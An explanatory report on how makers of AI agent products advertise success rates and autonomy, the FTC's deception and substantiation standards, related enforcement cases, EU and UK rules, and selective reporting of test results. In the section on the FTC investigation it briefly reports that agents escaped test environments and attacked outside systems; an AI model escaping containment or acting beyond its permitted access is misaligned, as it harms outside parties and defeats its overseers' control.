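# Disclosure Standards for Reliability and Autonomy Claims About AI Agent Products

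## What agent products claim and what their makers disclose

An AI agent is software that accepts a goal from a person and takes most or all of the steps toward it by itself, such as looking up records, filling in forms, running code, sending messages or moving money. An ordinary chatbot leaves any action to the person reading its answer, whereas an agent's mistake can cost someone money before anyone sees it. Companies now sell agents for customer service, programming, office work and web browsing, and advertise them with impressive figures. Buyers usually cannot tell how the companies arrived at those figures. Disclosure standards are voluntary or legal rules about what companies should publish so that buyers can tell.

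### The parts of an agent product

An agent product is a commercial AI system that takes actions through software tools to reach a goal its user sets. It is built around a model, now nearly always a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. To act as an agent, such as by issuing a refund, the model needs surrounding software called a scaffold. The scaffold includes standing instructions, tools (connections to other software, such as an order database or a payment system), a memory of earlier steps, and rules on when to retry or give up.

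A customer might ask an online shop for a refund on a broken kettle. The scaffold passes the message to the model with the shop's refund policy and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The scaffold performs the lookup and returns the result, and the model produces the next step. This repeats until the refund goes through, the agent refuses it, or the case is passed to a member of staff. A run is one such attempt at one task.

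Several companies may be involved in a single run. A developer builds the agent product or the model inside it. A deployer uses the product with its own customers, staff or data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes on its website how the software company Intercom built a customer-service agent called Fin on top of Claude, and how firms such as Synthesia and Lightspeed use Fin to serve their own customers. Anthropic and Intercom are both developers here, and Synthesia and Lightspeed are deployers.

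The same model can perform well in one product and badly in another. For example, without a tool for checking whether a parcel arrived, a model has only the customer's word and may miss a false claim it could otherwise catch. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that safety-relevant behaviour depends on planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model. They do not measure this, though it is hard to see how it could be otherwise.

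Published figures rarely show how much each part of an agent product, such as the model or the scaffold, contributes to its performance. Anthropic reports that Fin, when it ran on Claude, resolved 51% of customers' queries on average. Intercom now runs Fin on its own models and advertises 76%. The scaffold and the set of customers may also have changed between the two figures, so an outsider cannot tell what caused the increase. Figures from companies that use Fin are also hard to compare. In Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent*, one company says Fin resolves 65% of its support volume, while another reports an "automation rate" of 83% and adds that "deflection rate" is the preferred term. Deflection usually means that a conversation never reached staff, which includes cases where the user gave up, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

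### Four kinds of claim

Most of what sellers say about agents concerns the success rate, the time or labour saved, the ability to work without people, or safety.

The most familiar claim is the success rate. On 10 September 2026 Salesforce (2026) announced that it had bought Fin, and credited the agent with an "industry-leading average resolution rate of 76%". Salesforce does not define a resolution in the announcement. Fin's own page gives the 76% as an average across more than 12,000 customers, but does not make clear whether every customer counts equally, regardless of how many conversations each has.

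Claims about time saved tend to be based on arithmetic. On 22 October 2026 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, announced that 300 customers had run 6 million automated workflows in five weeks and had saved an estimated 500,000 hours of manual work. According to a footnote, the estimate uses an industry benchmark of five minutes saved per workflow. Multiplying 6 million workflows by five minutes gives exactly 500,000 hours, so Zendesk could produce the figure without timing any employee. It gives no sign that a workflow would count for less if staff had to redo it.

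Amazon's frontier agents are a clear example of products advertised as working without people. In December 2025, the company's cloud division, AWS, launched three agents for software work. *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate software* (2025) says they "work for hours or days without constant intervention". The AWS product page, *Frontier agents*, omits "constant" and says they run "for hours or days without intervention". According to IT Brew's *AWS aims to accelerate agentic AI with frontier technology* (2025), AWS vice president Deepak Singh told a reporter that this holds only if everything goes right, and that the agents stop when they need human guidance or meet a problem they cannot solve. Buyers should probably want the agents to stop in those cases, but a team that plans to leave one running overnight needs to know how often it stops,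 which the phrase "without intervention" does not indicate.

Safety claims are the loosest. Fin's page, which carries figures as of June 2026, describes the agent as "built with trust, safety and reliability at the core" and supports this with a 99.8% service commitment and certificates including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Those two certificates concern how a company manages information security, so they don't show a buyer how often the agent pays the wrong person. Intercom also calls Fin "the safest AI Agent in customer service", citing an "industry-low hallucination rate". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The figure beside the phrase is 99.9%, which presumably means the share of answers free of hallucination, although read literally it is the share that contain one. Even on the first reading, the figure covers only the agent's statements and would miss mistaken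 actions, such as refunding the wrong order.

### "Resolves 90% of requests autonomously"

Suppose a developer sells a refund agent to online shops with the line "resolves 90% of requests autonomously". This invented example resembles real marketing lines, and it combines a success rate with a claim that the agent works without people.

The nearest real match comes from Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI agents resolve between 80 and 90% of support interactions at Zendesk's most advanced customers. The figure depends heavily on the restriction to "most advanced" customers. Zendesk also has more than one way of counting resolutions. Under its automated-resolution pricing, it charges for a conversation only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation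 confirms that the customer's issue was dealt with. Conversations that go to a person are free. Under a newer plan, the billable unit is a "conversational outcome", an issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both". Both are reasonable units to bill for, but only the automated resolution comes close to what most people would understand by "autonomously".

For the refund agent, the advertised line leaves at least these questions open:

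- What is a request? Every message about a refund, or only those left after the software has sent the hard ones to staff?
- Does "resolves" mean that the conversation ended, that the customer was satisfied, or that the decision was right under the shop's policy?
- Who judged that: the developer, the shop, the customer, or another AI model?
- Does "autonomously" leave room for an employee who approves each payment, or who repairs the damage the next morning?
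- Did the 90% come from a test with made-up requests, from one enthusiastic shop, or from all the shops that use the product, and over what period?
- Which version of the model and scaffold produced it, and is that the version on sale?
- Would the agent reach the same decision if the same request came in twice?
- What share would the shop's own staff have resolved?
- What happened to the other 10%, and how many of the 90% were refunds that the shop should never have paid?

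Wrongly paid refunds are especially hard to count. Customers who receive them have little reason to complain or reopen the conversation within 72 hours, so any measure that relies on complaints will record these errors as successes.

### What the AI Agent Index found

The AI Agent Index is the best survey of how many of these questions a buyer could answer from what developers publish. Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge led it with researchers at MIT, Harvard Law School, Stanford and elsewhere. It describes the market as of 31 December 2025.

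Staufer and colleagues selected 30 products from 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to work with limited oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment, and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent, for instance through a company valuation of at least $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, five operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 are business platforms on which companies build agents for their own workflows.

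The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, covering matters from the legal entity behind the product to emergency stops and known security incidents. Seven of the researchers did the annotation, each taking particular fields across all the products for consistency, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public documentation, websites, demonstrations, papers and policies. They opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but ran no experiments. On 12 December 2025 they sent each company a link to the draft entries and invited corrections by 11 January. About 23% responded in some form, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

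The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). In the eight fields on safety and evaluation, 135 of 240 entries (56%) are empty. Of the 30 products, 25 have no published internal safety results and 23 have no information on third-party testing. Business platforms, the group closest to a refund agent, have the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications.

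The AI Agent Index's summary page, *Further Details*, reports that developers share a lot about product features but little about safety practices. That is fair for features, but the contrast is much weaker for measured results. Only nine of the 30 products have published results on capability benchmarks (standard sets of tasks, here in coding or computer use), compared with five that have published internal safety results. Most developers published neither. Buyers will therefore find only slightly more evidence for success rates than for safety.

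The information developers publish is often about the model rather than the product. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model. The Index credits only four products with their own system card, a published document on a system's intended use, test results and limits: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even that count may be too high, because Claude Code's entries on risks and safety results cite a section of the card for Opus 4.5, the model it runs on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

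The Index acknowledges most of its limits. It tested none of the 30 agents, so it cannot show whether any of them is safe or reliable, or whether the well-documented products work better than the others. It uses "None found" where nothing public turned up and "None" only for a confirmed absence. A developer marked "None found" may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results to itself, or shown them only to large customers. Readers also cannot infer much from a company's silence between mid-December and mid-January. The Index draws only on documents in English and Mandarin, and the survey is now almost a year old.

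The Index has two further gaps that matter for a claim like the refund agent's. It excludes products built for a single domain, so an agent that handled only refunds would not have qualified, and none of its 45 fields covers the evidence behind an advertised success rate. The Index does show how much a diligent outsider could learn, and a small shop that can't run its own tests will never know much more than that.

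### Agent washing

In *Agent Washing* (2026), the law firm Debevoise applies that term to companies that call conventional automation "agentic", overstate how autonomous, reliable or profitable an agent is, or fail to disclose the risks of using one. Such inflated claims are easy to make because the word "agent" is so broad. Debevoise points out that it can refer to a chatbot that makes a single call to another program or to a system that plans and acts across a whole company's software.

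Omitting a limitation can mislead a buyer as much as exaggerating a capability. A buyer who reads "resolves 90% of requests autonomously" will assume, unless told otherwise, that the requests are ordinary and that nobody checks the agent's work. If the developer knows that an employee has to approve every refund above a modest sum and doesn't disclose this, the buyer ends up with the same false belief that a lie would have produced. Often a single claim both omits and exaggerates. Debevoise gives the example of an agent that needs approval before it communicates with anyone outside the company, which the firm says nobody should market as autonomous execution. The word "autonomous" is an overstatement there only because of the approval step that the seller failed to mention.

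Debevoise recommends a materiality test, under which a company should disclose the limitations that matter to whether the system is safe to use as described, such as unreliable performance or dependence on human review. No seller can list every limitation, and a very long list would hide the few that matter. The firm is writing for companies that fear lawsuits from investors, but the test works as well for a shop that is about to let an agent handle its refunds.

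The harder problem is that a company that has made a bold claim has an incentive to stay quiet when the results disappoint. Debevoise warns that once a company has linked its agents to growth or efficiency, plaintiffs can treat later admissions of weak performance as evidence that the earlier statements were false. This is a good argument for printing the limits beside the claim from the start. Vague claims also give companies some protection, since "assists with analysis" is hard to disprove. The refund agent's developer gave up that protection by claiming 90%, a figure that a shop with complete records could check in an afternoon, provided the two sides had first agreed on what counts as a request and as resolving it.

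## Working out what a claim promises and what evidence the law demands

Under US law, a claim means what a reasonable buyer would take it to mean, and a developer needs evidence for that meaning before publishing the claim. The developer of the refund agent therefore cannot wait for a complaint and then pick a definition of "request" or "resolves" that makes its 90% figure true.

The most important statute here is the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces it. Two policy statements from the 1980s still describe how the agency judges advertising. They were written with painkillers and television aerials in mind, but they also fit software agents well.

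### The test for deception

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said it would act against a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The agency does not have to show that the advertisement actually misled anyone.

The first step is to determine what an advertisement claims. An express claim is stated outright, while an implied claim is one a reader infers from the wording. To identify implied claims, the FTC reads the whole advertisement, including the placement of its phrases, which is often enough to settle the meaning. When the inference is less obvious, the FTC looks for outside evidence, such as a consumer survey.

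If reasonable buyers could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it. It does not hold sellers to outlandish readings. In its example, an American baker may sell "Danish pastry" even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark.

What counts as reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same logic, it should assume a more trusting reader when the refund agent is advertised to people who run small online shops than when it is pitched to a bank's purchasing department, whose staff may know to ask how a vendor counts resolutions.

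A claim can mislead because it is false or because it leaves out something the buyer needed to understand it. The FTC says some omissions are lawful even where the missing information would have helped consumers, because the duty to disclose depends on what the advertisement has led them to expect. Suppose an employee approves the payments that an AI agent prepares. A developer that promises only to "help with refund requests" has little to correct, but if it adds "autonomously", it has to disclose the employee's role.

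A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that companies rarely pay to advertise things buyers don't care about. It presumes the same of implied claims that the seller intended and, usually, of information about a product's central characteristics, such as its safety, cost or performance. For other implied claims, it may want evidence, such as higher prices for products with the advertised feature. The refund agent's developer would quickly lose an argument that its success rate claim is immaterial, since the success rate is the main reason to buy the product.

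### Holding the evidence first

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must hold before it makes an objective claim. In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasoned that a seller making any objective claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. A seller without one therefore deceives buyers about its evidence, even if the claim is true. A developer that advertised a guessed figure of 90% would break the law even if the figure were correct.

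In practice, a company that made a claim without adequate evidence would probably avoid a case if the claim turned out to be true, because the FTC accepts that a complaint is often inappropriate when later evidence proves the claim. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, and how broad an order should be. But it will not delay a case while a company runs the test it should have run before advertising, and it will not accept entirely new evidence in place of inadequate earlier evidence.

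How much evidence is enough varies. Where an advertisement does not refer to any particular kind of support, the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* ranks the experts' view as the most important of these.

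For the refund agent, most of the factors favour a fairly demanding standard. The claim is a specific performance figure for software that pays out money. If the figure is false, a shop that relies on it may cut its support staff and then pay refunds it doesn't owe. The evidence also costs little compared with what, say, drug advertising requires, because the developer can keep records of what its software did and pay people to check a sample. The benefit of a true claim favours a somewhat less demanding standard, because one that only the largest companies could afford to meet would stop small developers from making true claims about good products.

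The experts' view usually counts for more than any other factor, but it gives the developer the least guidance. Specialists in drug testing broadly agree on what a good trial looks like, while there is much less agreement about how many runs an agent needs, on which cases, or who should judge the results.

A stricter rule applies when the advertisement itself mentions evidence. If a company writes "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects it to have at least the support it advertised. In its guide for small businesses, the FTC gives the example of a claim that two out of three doctors recommend a painkiller, which would need a reliable survey to support it. A developer that advertised "90% in independent tests" would likewise need independent tests, and even thorough records of its own would not be enough.

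An advertisement can also imply a level of support without stating it, and the seller must then have that level of support. A figure such as 98.3% arguably does this, because its precision suggests measurement. Most buyers would still assume that a rounder figure, such as 90%, had been measured.

### Puffery and fine print

The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and it rarely pursues claims about matters of taste. Fin's claim to be "built with trust, safety and reliability at the core" is probably puffery, because no test could show it to be false. "The safest AI Agent in customer service" is harder to dismiss as puffery, since it makes a comparison with rivals and appears beside a percentage. The agency once rejected a puffery defence for a television aerial sold as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase, placed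 among other exaggerated claims, would make buyers more inclined to believe the aerial was better than others.

Fine print protects sellers less than many of them seem to expect. The FTC warns that accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. A seller may break the law at the first contact even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. If the developer claimed on its home page that the refund agent resolves 90% of requests "autonomously", and mentioned only in the contract that staff approve large payments, it would be in a weak position. The developer would be much safer writing, in the same type size, "resolves 90% of the refund requests it accepts; staff approve large payments".

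The agency is also slower to act when a product is inexpensive, often bought and easy to judge, because sellers of such products depend on repeat business. Sayyed (2026) argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, that many general-purpose AI services fit this description. The refund agent doesn't fit it well, because a shop chooses such a product only once every few years and rarely discovers wrongly paid refunds.

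### What the refund agent's line promises

The express claim is that the agent resolves 90% of requests autonomously. A shop owner could reasonably infer several other things from it, and the FTC expects sellers to foresee the reasonable readings of their advertisements and have evidence for each.

| What a shop owner may take the line to say | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| The 90% covers all the refund requests a shop receives | Results for every request, including those the software sends to staff before the agent tries them |
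| My shop will get roughly 90% | Results from shops with similar goods, policies and customers, or the range across shops |
| No employee takes part | Records of every approval, correction and takeover among the "resolved" cases |
| The request stays resolved | Follow-up long enough to catch reopened cases, plus a check for refunds that the shop should not have paid |

Some of these readings are more certain than others. "No employee takes part" is so close to the ordinary meaning of "autonomously" that the FTC would hardly need a survey to establish it. It would hardly need one for "all requests" either, because the line contains no restriction. "Resolves" clearly suggests that the matter is closed, but a survey might be the only way to learn whether buyers expect it to stay closed for three days or three months.

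The promise about the buyer's own shop is the most debatable. Shop owners know that businesses differ, and a developer could say that nobody takes an average for a guarantee. Sayyed notes that courts let the FTC rely on its own reading only where an implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement, and this one may not be. The developer could remove the doubt by saying where the 90% figure came from. If it came from a single shop that sells one kind of kettle, the developer would have an obvious reason to leave that out, even though buyers could reasonably want to know it.

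### How the test has worked on AI products

The case that most resembles the refund agent's is the FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described it in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). Workado advertised an accuracy of 98.3%. According to the FTC's complaint, in Workado's internal tests the tool was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing, a rate Mufarrige compared to a coin flip. Workado also said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic text effectively.

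The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making accuracy claims about its detection tools without competent and reliable evidence. The case was legally easy because the company's own results contradicted its advertisement. It still supports the point in the second row of the table that a developer takes a large risk if it advertises one figure to all buyers after finding that the product does far worse on the material many of them will give it.

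DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer. An order that Sayyed dates to 14 January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. Sayyed criticizes the FTC's newer AI proposals but does not object to cases like this. He writes that the traditional analysis "applies without modification" when a company makes an express claim that could be proved false and has nothing to support it.

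Of these cases, Air AI is the closest to agents in subject matter, but less so in legal theory. The company sold "conversational AI" and, according to Mufarrige, claimed it could replace human customer-service representatives. The FTC sued in August 2025 and settled in March 2026. Its settlement announcement says the company and its owners misled entrepreneurs and small businesses about likely earnings and refund guarantees, and misrepresented how well their services performed. The proposed order contains an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $50,000 because the defendants could not pay. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence.

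Most of the charges against Air AI concerned money that buyers expected to make, so the FTC did not have to decide how often an agent must complete a call before its seller may say it replaces staff. No court decided this either, because Air AI, Workado and DoNotPay all settled. The cases show what the agency considers worth pursuing, but an honest developer must still largely guess how much evidence it needs.

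The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, has reviewed claims closer to those that most sellers of agents make. In 2025 it examined Microsoft's claims for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had advertised productivity gains based on a study in which 67%, 70% and 75% of users, after successively longer periods of use, said that Copilot made them more productive. The NAD found that the study measured perceived productivity and was a poor fit for a claim about actual productivity. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

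The same reasoning would be a problem for any seller that counts a request as resolved because the customer clicked a smiling face. NAD cannot fine anyone, however, and the FTC has said that approval from a self-regulatory group does not shield a company from prosecution.

### Rytr and the proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC has also retreated from one of its AI cases, setting aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce customer reviews in bulk, and in 2024 the agency treated the tool itself as a means of deceiving consumers. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, had dissented.

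Mufarrige explains that the complaint against Rytr did not allege that the company had supplied deceptive material or had reason to know that a particular customer would use the tool to break the law, and that it gave too little weight to the benefits of AI. This reasoning protects companies whose products other people might misuse, but not companies that misdescribe their own products. In the same speech, Mufarrige cited Workado and Air AI as examples of enforcement that helps the AI market grow.

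On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a broader proposal, a policy statement under which AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The proposal followed an executive order from President Trump, and both sitting commissioners voted to publish it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the argument that AI companies have marketed their products, explicitly and implicitly, as giving the best answer they can, so steering the output away from a correct answer without telling users may be deceptive. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says in its opening that this holds even when a company is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. A company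 may be able to avoid the problem by making clear that it puts other aims ahead of those its users would expect.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. Its Federal Register entry still described it as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls a policy statement the least binding of the FTC's tools, so even a final version would have limited force.

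Sayyed's objections matter most for advertising because he tests the proposal against the FTC's own 1983 statement. The agency derives a single promise, that AI systems aim for the best possible output, from several companies' marketing. Some of that marketing consists of lines like "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed considers textbook puffery. He argues that the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence for each company and each claim to show that consumers hear a specific promise in such a phrase. The agency cites a figure as evidence that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. Sayyed thinks this shows that people rely on the answers, but is weak evidence of what they believe the company trained its system to do.

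Others reach similar conclusions. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, examined what the major AI providers promise and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcing its theory. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects to the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose the proposal mainly on free-speech grounds in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They also argue that "accuracy" makes little sense as a description of a language model's behaviour as a whole, just as it does for a search engine's ranking, because many requests have no single correct answer.

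That last objection is much weaker when applied to the refund agent. A shop's written policy settles whether most refunds are due, so a reviewer can tell whether the agent handled a case correctly. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to what someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, and an agent's actions can often be verified. The three advocacy groups accept that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' marketing claims.

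The proposal would do little to help a shop find out whether the 90% figure is true. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts it with the agency's earlier work, which mostly concerned deceptive claims about what AI could do. According to Sayyed, a footnote in the proposal distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by the technology's limits. Most failed refunds would be errors of the second kind, and the 1980s statements already cover a seller that misstates how often they happen.

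### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

The FTC took a harder tone in autumn 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. At a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC Chairman Ferguson rejected the idea that an agent's independence shields the company behind it. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson compared agents to ordinary tools, saying that when a tool does what a person tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story".

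A chairman's comments at an event bind nobody, so Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in inferring from them that companies now face a de facto federal standard requiring detailed logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. Still, without such logs, a developer accused of exaggerating its agent's autonomy would struggle to show a reasonable basis for its claim.

Five days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Zweifel-Keegan adds that reports also named METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

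On 14 October the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but the details come from one unnamed source in *Scoop*, Curi's (2026) report for Axios. Each demand reportedly runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The source also said the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. OpenAI responded that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

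The request for marketing materials bears on disclosure. With both sets of documents, investigators could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff knew about how those safeguards had failed, much as the FTC compared 98.3% with 53.2% in the Workado case. The FTC has not announced a finding against either company, and incidents during testing do not by themselves show that an advertisement was false.

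### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In the United States, consumer protection also extends to business buyers such as online shops. The FTC brought the Air AI case largely on behalf of entrepreneurs and small businesses, and it adjusts its test to the advertisement's audience, whether or not those people are buying for a company.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. It also lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader's evidence is missing or inadequate. The directive defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession, such as a parent who pays for a personal shopping agent, so it generally does not protect a shop that licenses a refund agent.

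A separate EU directive from 2006, on misleading and comparative advertising, covers advertising to traders such as the shop and also lets authorities demand evidence. It lacks the consumer directive's detailed rules on omissions and its list of banned practices. Some member states go further. Italy, for example, extends its consumer rules to very small businesses.

The United Kingdom also has separate rules for consumers and business buyers. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide for itself that a company has misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Business buyers have to rely on 2008 regulations against misleading marketing, which that fining power does not cover.

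The UK's advertising code gives business buyers more protection. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry-funded body that applies it, expects advertisers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim, much like the FTC's rule. The code also counts anyone likely to see an advertisement as a consumer, including people who see it at work. A small British shop could therefore complain about "resolves 90% of requests autonomously" without paying for a lawyer. The advertiser would probably have to withdraw the advertisement, but that would not recover any wrongly paid refunds.

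### No common test, and little help before the sale

None of these laws makes two developers' figures comparable. One developer might count a request as resolved when the customer stops writing, and another might count it only after a reviewer has confirmed that the refund was due. If each explains its definition clearly and has good evidence for its figure, both can lawfully advertise a 90% resolution rate, although the second agent is probably much better. The FTC has occasionally prescribed a test method, as it did for home insulation, but it has no such rule for agents.

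Advertisers must also have evidence for their claims, but they don't have to publish it. The FTC collects it through non-public requests to individual companies and has said it will rarely reveal an inquiry before it ends, so the publicity around OpenAI and Anthropic is unusual. A shop comparing refund agents will normally see neither the evidence for a claim nor any sign that the FTC has asked for it.

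Enforcement also tends to come long after the purchase. The FTC traces Air AI's conduct to at least February 2023, two and a half years before it sued. A business that bought the service that month waited about three years for a settlement.

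## Fixing the test in advance and reporting all the results

Because a developer may keep its evidence private, it can test its agent many times and base its claim on the best result. This practice, which researchers call selective reporting, can mislead buyers even if the advertised figure is genuine, because they never learn about the worse results.

Suppose the refund agent's developer builds 20 versions that differ only in the wording of their instructions, and each would resolve 84% of requests in the long run (the figures here are invented). The developer tests each version once, on its own random sample of 100 requests. Some samples contain more easy requests by chance, so the scores vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 100), or about 3.7 percentage points. A single version has only a 6% chance of scoring 90% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so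 is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. On average, the best of the 20 scores is 90.5%.

The developer could then advertise 90% for an agent that resolves 84%. If the developer tested the winning version again on 100 new requests, the score would average 84%. Larger tests reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it. With 1,000 requests per version, the best score would still average about 86%.

If the versions really differ in quality, it is sensible to choose the one with the highest score as the product. But advertising the score used to choose it is a mistake, because that score was partly due to luck.

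A developer with only one version can get the same effect by trying several definitions of success. The review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci et al., 2026) describes a trial that researchers reanalysed using eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds of bleeding in one group ranged from 23% to 94% of the odds in the other, so the same trial could appear to show a large difference or almost none.

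### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented AI case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by a score calculated from these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They traced 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

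The researchers entered the same model twice, without telling the site that the two were identical, to see how much a second attempt could help. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the gap was luck, but a company free to publish either score would pick 1069. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart with nine models in between, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

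The study does not show how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the final scores of its private versions. Their simulations don't show this either, since the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The team discloses that most of its members worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The experiment with identical copies is small, but it doesn't depend on any of this.

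Outsiders could find traces of Chatbot Arena's private tests, but a developer that tests a refund agent on its own computers leaves no traces for them to find. Vaccaro (2026) lists the choices available to anyone who runs experiments with AI agents, such as which model to use, how to word the instructions, and whether to redesign the experiment after seeing the results. Vaccaro argues that these choices are easy to exploit and hard to detect, partly because another attempt costs so little.

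### What medicine asks of a trial

Medical researchers have spent decades developing rules against selective reporting. Most of these rules concern randomised trials, which assign patients at random to the treatment or a comparison such as a placebo.

The first safeguard is to enter the trial in a public registry, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, before enrolling anyone. If the results disappoint and nobody publishes them, outsiders can still see the entry and ask what happened. Leading medical journals have required registration for publication since 2005, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* A 2007 US law also requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion.

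In the registry entry, the researchers name a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. This stops them from measuring ten things and presenting whichever improved as the purpose of the trial. An outcome such as "less pain" is too vague to prevent this, so the entry should give the pain scale, the time of measurement, and whether the researchers will compare average scores or the share of patients who improved.

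When the trial is over, the researchers publish a flow diagram showing how many people they assigned to each group, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out and why, and how many are in the final analysis. Without it, researchers could leave out participants who did badly, and readers could not tell.

Most of these requirements appear in CONSORT, a checklist for trial reports that dates from 1996. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version, which has 30 items. Several close off less obvious ways to improve a result:

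- Researchers must explain how they chose the number of participants and when they would stop early, which makes it harder to end a trial at a lucky moment.
- They must report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons, so that a new outcome cannot pass for the original one.
- They must say how they defined and looked for harms, because a trial that never looked for side effects will report few.
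- They must describe the treatment as patients actually received it, in case it differed from the plan.

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* asks researchers to describe the skills users need, the setting in which the system works, and how people handle its inputs and outputs. Without these details, a hospital might assume that a system tested with specialists at hand will do as well when they are absent.

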